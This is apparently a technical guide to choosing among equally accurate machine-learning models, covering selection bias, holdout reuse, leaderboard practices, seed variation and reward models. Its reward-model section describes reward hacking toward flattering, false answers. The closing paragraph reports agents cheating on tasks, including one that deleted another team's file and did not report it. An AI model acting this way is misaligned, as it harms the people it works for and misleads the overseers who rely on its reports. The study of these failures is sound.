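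A simple measure of flatness can differ between two models that behave identically. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, might output v × max(0, u × x) for an input x. The weights u = 1, v = 1 give the same outputs as u = 10, v = 0.1. For a positive x, adding 0.1 to v changes the output by 0.1x in the first network and by x in the second. By this test, the second looks ten times as sensitive, although the two would be equally accurate on any target.

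Some flatness measures correct for the scale of the weights, but a team would still need evidence that the corrected measure ranks tied models correctly under shift. Training methods that seek flat regions, often by averaging weights, may produce better models, but that wouldn't show that flatness can rank existing models.

### The geometry of internal representations

*TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a score that needs no target data and is based on how a network arranges the source data internally. For each class, a program links images whose representations are close together in the network's last internal layer. It then measures how complex the resulting graph is, how regular it is locally, and whether it contains loops or breaks into pieces. The score is a weighted sum of these measurements and of how far they conflict. The program chooses the weights so that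 rotating the representation or adding slight noise barely changes the score, while shuffling the labels or features worsens it.

The main test used 21 checkpoints from one training run on CIFAR-10. The score had a rank correlation of 0.945 with accuracy on a new set of similar photographs, and it identified the best checkpoint. But these checkpoints were far from tied, since one alternative score picked a checkpoint with 71.25% accuracy when the best had 89.75%. Any measure that changed steadily during training would have ranked such checkpoints well. The main comparison includes only variants of the paper's own score, so it doesn't show whether the score did better than validation accuracy or taking the last checkpoint.

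Another result has a stated sample size of 105, but that is 21 checkpoints, each tested at five levels of image corruption. Three other experiments used only five or six models each, and the last used two runs of 21 checkpoints on a network of research papers.

Hazratian and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that progress in training inflates the correlations. In the experiment on research papers, they correct for this by controlling for training time and validation accuracy. The correlation with accuracy on later papers then fell from 0.94 to 0.37 for one measure of loops, and from 0.96 to −0.29 for one measure of fragmentation. The corrected figures are more relevant to tied models, but are too weak and inconsistent to justify choosing a model by this score.

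### Comparing paths through training

*Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, Richter and colleagues, 2025) uses a few unlabelled target images to decide which checkpoint of a training run to keep. The method feeds source and target images to every checkpoint and records simple statistics of each layer's activations, such as their mean. As training continues, the two sets of statistics tend to change in the same direction for a time. The method looks for the point where they begin to move in opposite directions and chooses a checkpoint near it. It assumes that performance on the target doesn't peak later than on the source.

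The table gives results for a large network trained on ImageNet, using five target images at a time. The last column shows the highest target accuracy of any checkpoint.

| Target | Chosen by source accuracy | Neural Coherence | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 35.75% | 36.34% | 37.72% |
| ImageNet-R | 34.08% | 34.32% | 35.32% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled an earlier model) | 14.58% | 14.45% | 14.58% |
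| ObjectNet | 36.55% | 36.51% | 36.55% |

The method gained 0.6 and 0.2 points on the first two targets. On the others, choosing by source accuracy already gave the best checkpoint, and choosing with five images instead lost very little. The method gained more when the researchers trained a new last layer for a different task, with 2.1 points for recognising food and 1.7 for species. On two further tasks there was nothing to gain, and the method either matched choosing by source accuracy or fell 0.3 points short.

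Guiroy and colleagues repeated the experiments in the table 250 times, changing the five target images but not the network, so the narrow error margins don't show how the results would vary between training runs. They also tested small networks on tasks with one labelled example per class, where the method closed an average of 48% of the gap between the checkpoint chosen by validation accuracy and the best one.

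Five unlabelled images are easy to obtain, so the X-ray team could use the method to choose when to stop a run. The team couldn't use it to choose among 50 finished models with different seeds, because the method requires finding a turning point in an ordered sequence and the seeds have no natural order.

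## Keeping the choice from overfitting the validation data

Whichever measure a team uses, it chooses the candidate with the best score, and the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose the X-ray team trains 20 models that are all exactly 90% accurate and scores them on 1,000 images. By Jordan's formula for the variance from luck, error/(2n), their scores have a standard deviation of √(0.10/2,000), or 0.71 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will typically score about 91.3% but average 90% on new images. This 1.3-point overstatement is called selection bias, and it arises because the team chose the model for its high score.

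The table gives the average bias for equally good models with 10% error.

| Candidates | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

### An inflated score and a worse choice

If all the candidates are equally good, selection bias makes the winner's estimated accuracy too high but can't lead to a worse choice. Noise can do that only when the models' true accuracies differ. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 models have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The winner on 1,000 images would then score about 1.6 points above the average, but its true lead would be only about 0.5 points. The best of the 20 would have a true lead of about 0.9 points, so the team would lose about 0.4 points of accuracy to noise. The winner would still be a better choice than a model picked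 at random.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that long tuning can make the model itself worse. They tuned a classifier on 1,000 synthetic datasets of 64 examples each, adjusting its settings step by step to lower the cross-validation error. That error kept falling on average, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. The later steps were fitting quirks of each dataset's 64 examples.

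They also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has one setting for how quickly the similarity between two cases falls with distance, and the flexible version has a separate setting for each input feature. The simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version on only one. With perfect tuning, the flexible version would never do worse, because it can copy the simple one by making all its settings equal. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training cases, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but misclassified 22.8% of test cases, against 16.7% for the simple version.

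Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias. If the score is two points too low for every candidate, their order doesn't change, but a noisy score can put the wrong model first even if it is right on average.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) define the two harms separately in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. Meta-overfitting is the gap between the selected setting's true error and its validation error. Overtuning is the amount by which the selected setting's true error exceeds the lowest true error of any setting that had the best validation score earlier in the search.

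| Leading setting | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| After 50 trials | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| After 500 trials | 9.8% | 11.6% |

At the end of the search, meta-overfitting is 11.6 − 9.8 = 1.8 points and overtuning is 11.6 − 11.0 = 0.6 points. The search had at one point reduced the true error by 1.5 points, so overtuning reversed 40% of that reduction.

Schneider and colleagues calculated this share for searches from seven earlier studies, leaving out the 38.5% of searches that hardly improved on their starting point. About 60% of the remaining searches had no overtuning, and in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. Overtuning was almost absent in one study but affected more than half of the searches in two others.

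In an analysis of 14,400 random searches, each trying 500 settings on a dataset of 500 to 5,000 examples, larger datasets reduced both meta-overfitting and the winner's true shortfall from the best setting tried. Cross-validation also reduced both. Compared with a single held-out portion, five rounds of five-fold cross-validation reduced meta-overfitting by 2.8 percentage points of accuracy and the shortfall by 0.7 points.

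The two harms can also move in opposite directions. Some searches used a new random split of the data for each setting tried. With a single held-out portion and AUC as the measure, this increased meta-overfitting by 0.055 but reduced the true shortfall by 0.006. A team that judged this method by how much it inflated scores would have rejected it, even though it chose better settings.

### A bound for a fixed list of models

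How wrong can the scores be? For a single model and n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured accuracy is off by ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²). Now suppose the team has k models and fixed the list before seeing any validation results. The chance that at least one score is off by ε or more can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 2ke^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

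ε = √[ln(2k/δ)/(2n)].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score on the list, including the winner's, is within ε of its true value. For n = 1,000 images and δ = 5%, ε is 4.3 points for one model, 5.8 for 20, 7.3 for 1,000 and 9.4 for a million. The limit ε grows slowly with the number of models k, as √(log k/n). The 5.8-point limit for 20 models is much wider than the typical bias of 1.3 points because it holds for any error rate and covers unlucky validation samples as well as average ones.

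### Why feedback makes it worse

Teams often look at the results so far before deciding what to try next. The list of models then depends on the validation data, so the bound for a fixed list no longer applies. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) notes that a simple strategy of this kind can bias a score by as much as √(k/n), where k is the number of models tried and n is the number of validation examples.

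An extreme example shows how this happens. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so no model can be more than 50% accurate on new data. The team scores k models that guess at random. If a model scores below 50%, the team reverses all its answers. The models' scores now exceed 50% by about 0.4/√n on average. The team then combines the k models by majority vote.

On any validation image, each model pushes the vote slightly towards the right answer. These pushes add up in proportion to k, while the random part of the vote grows only as √k. The vote's accuracy on the validation set is therefore about Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. When k is much smaller than n, this is roughly 0.5 + 0.32√(k/n). The table gives the results for 1,000 images.

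| Models tried | Best single model's score | Majority vote's score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Many teams average the checkpoints that did best in validation and then score the average on the same images, which can overfit the choice to them.

Counting the possible models gives an upper limit on the overfitting. On 1,000 images, a model can get any number from 0 to 1,000 right, so each result has 1,001 possible values. After 49 results, a team that follows a fixed strategy could reach any of 1,001⁴⁹ models for its 50th try. With that number in place of k, the formula for ε gives 41 points, compared with 6.2 for a fixed list of 50 models.

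### Thresholdout

Limiting what the team learns from each result reduces the problem. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the team and a holdout set, which is labelled data that the team can't see. It works as follows:

1. The team sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. The program adds a little random noise to T.
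2. For each model the team submits, the program calculates the accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by no more than the noisy threshold plus some fresh noise, the program returns the training accuracy. The team learns only that the two figures are close.
4. Otherwise the program returns the holdout accuracy with noise added, reduces B by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
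5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise hides the effect of any single holdout example, a property called differential privacy, so the team can't learn enough about individual examples to fit its next model to them.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with 10,000 random features and random labels, using 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for the holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was close to 50%. In another test, 20 of the features carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a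 good classifier using Thresholdout.

The formal guarantee needs far more data than this. The simpler of the paper's two conditions requires about 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β)/τ² holdout examples to keep every answer within a tolerance τ with probability 1 − β, where m is the number of submitted models and B is the budget. For 50 models, a tolerance of 5 points, β = 5% and a budget of one, that is about 5.1 million examples. With 50 models fixed in advance, about 1,500 would be enough. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with much weaker settings. A hospital that used those weaker settings, however, would have no guarantee.

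Thresholdout is also poorly suited to choosing among tied models. With a threshold of 4 points, as in the experiment, it can't reveal a half-point difference. And a large network may be 100% accurate on its training images and 90% on new ones, a gap of 10 points, so every submission would use up some of the budget. The guarantee still holds if another estimate replaces the training accuracy, so the team could use its ordinary validation scores instead and use Thresholdout to protect a separate set.

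A simpler method in the same paper, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of failures. If the team submits 50 models and the program stops after two failures, only 1,226 sequences of answers are possible before the last submission. Counting at most that many models for each of the 50 submissions gives an ε of 8.6 points on 1,000 images, instead of 41. A hospital could do the same without special software by asking a colleague to hold the labels and report only whether each model meets a fixed standard.

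### What happened to heavily reused test sets

Researchers have compared models on the same public test sets for years, which should have produced severe overfitting if the worst case were typical. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this by collecting new images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

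Recht and colleagues divided the drop in accuracy from the old test set to the new one into three parts: overfitting to the old set, a difference between the old and new images, and chance. Chance could explain only about one percentage point. If overfitting were the main cause, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because their developers had more years of results on the old set to learn from. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

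*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop to noise in a measure of image quality, the share of people who agreed that an image matched its label. An image's measured share may be high partly by chance, so matching old and new images on this measure let in new images that were really less clear than the old ones. After correcting for this, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

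This evidence is more reassuring about large differences between models than about ties, since the ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the old images. The model that ranked first on the old images, with 82.9%, ranked third on the new ones, while the model that ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images after rounding, so the old ranking had not usefully separated them.

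### Why similar models overfit less

Mania and colleagues offer an explanation for why the expected overfitting did not appear. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When two models fail on the same images, an unusually easy set of images raises both scores, so testing the second model adds little to the chance that one scores unusually well by luck.

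For equally accurate models, the team can estimate selection bias from d, the share of images that only one model in a pair gets right. It can measure d directly from its validation results. The chance variation in each model's score that the other doesn't share has a standard deviation of √(d/(2n)), where n is the number of images. With 20 models and 1,000 images, the average bias is 1.3 points when d is 10% and 0.6 points when d is 2%.

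Similarity between models also improves the formal bounds. With 50,000 test images and an average accuracy of 75.6%, the usual bound guarantees that measured accuracy is within one percentage point of true accuracy for every model in a fixed list of up to about 257,000. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many models. Under the stronger assumption that all models get the easy images right and err independently on the rest, Mania and colleagues calculate that the limit rises to about 100 million.

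They found the same similarity on CIFAR-10 among models from automatic searches. Twenty of the highest-scoring network designs from one search had an average agreement of 97.6%, and the allowed number of models was 12 times the usual number. They leave open whether models for other tasks are as similar.

### Small groups and stress tests

That reassurance mostly disappears for the data a team uses to compare robustness. A set of 200 portable-machine images is 1/250 the size of the ImageNet validation set, so the bound for a fixed list of 50 models is 13.8 points instead of 0.9. Models are also less alike under shift, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with the copies of ResNet-50 they trained.

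Image benchmarks also have many classes, while a medical task often has two. Schneider and colleagues found that searches were more prone to overtuning on two-class tasks than on tasks with more classes. Their comparison used different measures for the two kinds of task, so the number of classes may not fully explain the difference.

However, a stress test is also more informative when the models differ more. The table shows the result of the team picking the best of 50 candidates, which average 14% error, on 200 portable-machine images. Chance variation in the measured error has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

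| True standard deviation between candidates | Winner's measured lead over the average | Winner's expected true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.2 points | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

The last row uses the spread that D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images. There, the small set exaggerates the winner's lead by 2.5 points but still leads to a good choice. In the middle row, the labels barely improve the team's choice. The measured leads in the first two rows are nearly the same, so the team can't tell from the winner's score alone which case applies. The split-half check on whether a ranking repeats can help.

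### Selective submission to leaderboards

Public leaderboards add another form of selection, because a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena scores language models using votes from visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions there. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025.

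Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on the leaderboard to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly states that the copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer can exploit ordinary noise by publishing the best of many scores. The copies had margins of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best score among 27 identical versions would be about 22 points too high on average.

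LMArena estimates a much smaller effect, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also objects that Singh and colleagues arbitrarily chose the spread between versions in their simulation. The simulation is also weak evidence because the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The size of the bias depends mainly on how many votes each version receives before the developer chooses.

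LMArena adds that the bias fades as new votes arrive, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Both points are fair, but if the score pools old and new votes, doubling the number of votes only halves the bias. A score based on new votes alone would remove it immediately. As a partial remedy, LMArena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

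The top-ranked model on a leaderboard may not be the best, even if nobody submits selectively. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) used data modelled on a popular leaderboard for open language models and redrew the test prompts many times. The top-ranked model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. A method similar to the model confidence set produced groups of 8 to 35 models, any of which might be the best.

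### A written rule and few criteria

A written rule is the easiest safeguard. The X-ray team should record its candidates, tolerance, groups, measure and tie-breaker before it sees any scores. This fixes the number of comparisons, so the team can estimate the selection bias and use the bound for a fixed list. The bias remains because the team still picks the highest of several noisy scores.

Without a rule, trying many robustness criteria becomes another search. Suppose the team has ten stress tests of 200 images, and all 50 candidates have a true error rate of 10% on each. If the team named one test in advance, the winner would look about 3.6 points better than the average. If it picks the most impressive result from all ten, it is choosing the best of 500 scores, and the lead grows to about 4.8 points. Even with only two equally good candidates, ten independent tests at the 5% level have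 a 40% chance of showing at least one significant difference.

The search over rules is easy to overlook because each criterion sounds reasonable. A team might consider four measures, three tolerances and three ways of grouping patients. That makes 36 possible rules, and several candidates may each win under some of them.

If several properties matter, the team can check them in order. It might first remove models outside the tolerance, then require at least 80% accuracy on each machine, and finally choose by worst-group accuracy. A fixed standard that most candidates clearly pass adds little noise to the choice. If the team later finds a good reason to change the rule, it should record the change and test the new choice on data it hasn't used.

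### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't remove selection bias if the team uses the same scores to choose the winner and to report its performance. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* makes the general point that resampling can't measure the effect of a selection step that takes place outside it. Cawley and Talbot's remedy is to treat selection as part of training and repeat it every time. This method, called nested cross-validation, has four steps:

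1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside.
2. Carry out the whole selection on the other four parts. This includes comparing the settings by cross-validation, applying the rule and retraining the winner.
3. Score that winner on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the five parts and average the scores.

The average estimates how well the whole procedure works on new data, not how well one model does, since each round may choose different settings. To get a model to use, the team runs the selection once more on all the data. With 20 settings and five inner parts, the evaluation takes 505 training runs and the final selection another 101.

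Cawley and Talbot found that on some datasets the bias from skipping this step was much larger than the differences between the learning algorithms being compared. The bias also favoured the algorithms most prone to overfitting during model selection, so it could change the algorithms' ranking.

For 50 finished models, the team can do something similar without retraining. It divides the 2,000 validation images into five parts, picks the model that scores best on four of them, and scores that model on the fifth. It does this five times, holding out a different part each time, and averages the five held-out scores. If a different model wins almost every round, the data provide little evidence about which is best. The check is valid only if nobody used these images earlier, for example to decide when to stop training.

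### Separate data and a locked test set

If the team has enough labeled images, it should choose the model on one set and report accuracy on another. With 3,000 images, it might choose on 2,000 and report on 1,000. For seeds with 10% error, this raises the chance variation in the comparison from 0.41 to 0.50 points, but the reported accuracy has no selection bias and a standard error of about 0.95 points.

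Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Lévesque on 118 datasets, in which holding out an extra set to choose the winner again led to worse models because it left less data for the search. With small datasets, repeating cross-validation to choose the model is a better use of the labels.

The team should report results on a locked test set that it opens only after choosing a model. The set needs to cover the property that decided the choice as well as average accuracy. If the team picked a model for its accuracy on the portable machine, it could measure that accuracy to within about 5 percentage points using a locked set with 200 images from that machine.

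The team should also decide beforehand what to do if the result is poor. If it switches to the runner-up because the winner did badly on the locked set, it has used that set for selection, and the runner-up's score there is no longer an unbiased estimate of its performance. The team can still deploy the runner-up, but it needs new labelled images to report how well that model works.

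## Choosing among language models and reward models

A language model's output is text or, when the model works as an agent, a series of actions such as running programs and editing files. Developers score the model on many benchmarks, each a set of tasks with its own marking rules. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Some important behaviours, such as cheating on a task, don't show up in the loss and may even raise a benchmark score.

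An average over benchmarks can also hide opposite strengths. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, so a team that wants a model to write software should use software tasks to decide whether models are tied. Index scores also change over time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 by late October, a change as large as the original gap between the two models.

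### Five sources of noise

Suppose the hospital wants a language model to answer questions about X-ray reports. It tests the candidates on 1,000 questions, five about each of 200 reports.

| Source of noise | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Which questions are in the test | Standard error over questions |
| Questions that share a report | Standard error over reports |
| Randomness in the answers | Ask each question several times |
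| Wording of the prompt | Score the same questions with several wordings |
| Training seed | Retrain with new seeds |

For a model with 75% accuracy, 1,000 independent questions would give a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/1,000), or 1.4 points. But a model that misreads a report may get all five questions about it wrong. With m questions per report and a correlation of ρ between results on the same report, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2 and the standard error is 2.0 points.

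To separate the randomness in the answers, let pᵢ be the chance that the model answers question i correctly. If the team asks each of n unrelated questions K times, the variance of the average score is

[Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K]/n.

Suppose the model always gets the same half of the questions right and has an even chance on each of the others. The standard error is 1.4 points with one answer per question and 0.9 with five, and it stays above about 0.8 however many answers are sampled. Sampling more answers per question helps more in a paired comparison, because much of the variation between questions cancels. If k of the K answers to a question are right, k(K − k)/[K(K − 1)] is an unbiased estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

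The wording or format of a test can reverse a comparison between models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which trained existing models to reason in Greek, all 12 fine-tuned versions appeared to have lost commonsense ability, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. Repeating the original test would not have revealed this, because the error was the same every time. A team should try several wordings and formats, including those its users will see, and check whether the candidates' ranking changes.

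### Variation between training runs

The Greek study also retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points, and the study reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points for its 1,000-question test. It describes the variation between runs as roughly twice the sampling variation, but three runs are too few to estimate that ratio precisely. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the true ratio could be from 1.3 to 16.

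The low run's score probably reflects more than bad luck. Most of its deficit came from logic, and the study traces such swings to a change in how a model answers. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Other behaviours hardly changed across the three runs, which all reasoned in Greek, with typical reasoning lengths of 132 to 152 words.

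With this much variation, a team would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect a 6.3-point difference between two training recipes 90% of the time, and about 40 per recipe to detect a 3.2-point difference. Few teams can train that many models. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, ran most of their configurations once and reported the spread between checkpoints of the same run, which leaves out variation between seeds. Their recipe gained at least 0.6 points in nine of 12 comparisons, so the comparisons together are better evidence than any one of them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, warns that for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, starting weights or data order can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%.

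These seed counts apply to judging a training recipe. But a hospital choosing among the three finished Greek models could reject the one trained with seed 43 if it really is worse.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

The classic demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary sentences, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. In these pairs the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, just as a doctor visiting a lawyer doesn't imply the lawyer visiting the doctor.

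Models with such differences can have the same loss, because loss depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next. Suppose two models both give that word a probability of 0.5, so both have a loss of 0.69. One gives "nurse" 0.4 and "surgeon" 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. It is Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each word. Here it is 0.4 ln 4 − 0.1 ln 4, or 0.42, whereas it would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

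Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used this measure to follow models through training. They took five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found four phases:

1. For about 16 steps, the models give all words similar probabilities.
2. Until about step 256, they grow alike as they learn how common each word is.
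3. Until about step 2,000, they grow apart as they begin to use context.
4. After that, larger models slowly grow alike again, while the smallest end up about as different as they began.

Loss fell through almost all of training, even while the models were diverging. They diverged more on rare words than on common ones, and more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" and "of". A hospital's stress test should therefore include rare drug names and diagnoses, because models trained from different seeds may differ little on ordinary prose.

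The models came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 50 training runs, ten at each size. In that project, training was mostly stable across seeds, with a few outlier runs. The largest models in both studies have 410 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. The trend with size suggests that larger models may differ less on ordinary text, but the Greek study shows that fine-tuning can still produce large differences in a model with 35 billion parameters.

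*Pre-training under infinite compute* provides another way to measure disagreement. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in seed and averaged the logarithms of their probabilities. The combined model's loss on a word equals the members' average loss plus ln Z, where Z is the sum, over all possible words, of the geometric mean of the members' probabilities. Z is 1 if the members agree completely and less than 1 otherwise, so the drop in loss measures their disagreement. According to the paper's fitted curves, a single 300-million-parameter model has a loss of about 3.60, which falls towards 3.34 as more models are combined. These models had only 200 million words or word pieces to learn from, so models trained on more text may disagree less.

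### Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Many language models learn from a reward model, a second network that scores answers during training. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score, called its reward. A common training method sets the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ at 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. Developers then adjust the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that its answers get higher rewards.

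The usual score for a reward model is its accuracy on held-out preferences, meaning the share of answer pairs it ranks the same way people did. This score ignores the size of the differences between rewards and covers only the kinds of answer in the preference data, and both omissions can matter a great deal.

Training often maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy, which discourages large changes. The best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

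π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its original probability. The table applies the formula to one prompt with β = 1 and three invented reward models. Each cell gives the reward and then the answer's share after training.

| Answer | Share before training | Sound reward model | Exploitable reward model | Flat reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 2 → 62% | 2 → 9% | 0.02 → 30% |
| Fair | 40% | 1 → 30% | 1 → 4% | 0.01 → 40% |
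| Poor | 29.9% | 0 → 8% | 0 → 1% | 0 → 30% |
| Flattering and false | 0.1% | 0 → 0.03% | 10 → 86% | 0 → 0.1% |

If the preference data contain only good, fair and poor answers, all three reward models are 100% accurate. But a language model trained with the exploitable reward model usually gives a bad answer that was very rare before training, and one trained with the flat reward model learns almost nothing.

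Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, attribute the second failure to low variance in the rewards over the policy's own answers. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each answer. Raising the number for answer y changes the average reward at a rate of π(y)(r(y) − r̄), where π(y) is the answer's current probability and r̄ is the average reward. The squares of these rates add up to at most the variance, Σ π(y)(r(y) − r̄)². If the variance is tiny, every adjustment has little effect and learning is slow, however accurate the reward model is.

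In this example, multiplying the flat model's rewards by 100 would fix the problem. Rescaling wouldn't help a reward model that scores all the likely answers almost equally and differs greatly only on answers the policy rarely gives. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly than a less accurate one with higher reward variance, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may work poorly for another.

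High variance doesn't make a reward model safe, though. In the table, the variance is 0.60 for the sound reward model, 0.68 for the exploitable one and 0.00006 for the flat one. Variance therefore distinguishes the flat model from the others but barely separates the sound model from the exploitable one.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied exploitable reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Reward models that performed alike on held-out preferences gave very different rewards once a policy had trained on them and its answers had changed. Combining several reward models reduced the problem, especially when they came from different pretraining seeds rather than only different fine-tuning seeds, but did not eliminate it because all the models sometimes shared the same error.

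A team can look for such errors before training a policy by sampling 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, scoring them with each reward model, and having people judge each model's top-scoring answer to every prompt. In the example, the 5,000 answers would include about five that were flattering and false. The exploitable model would score one of these highest for roughly 10% of prompts and the sound model for none, although both had perfect accuracy. The check can miss errors that only appear after much more training, so the team should repeat it on answers from a partly trained policy.

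### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Two of the strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, appear similarly capable but may behave differently. In November 2026, they were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on real work tasks. In an earlier round of that test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 65%. With only 11 tasks, that tie is weak evidence of equal ability. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 6 points. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall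 but considered it bad at software engineering. They found Fable 5.2 capable but expensive.

The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows cheating in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Fable 5.2 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A company that gave each model 10,000 similar tasks would expect about 80 cases of cheating from Astra and 410 from Fable.

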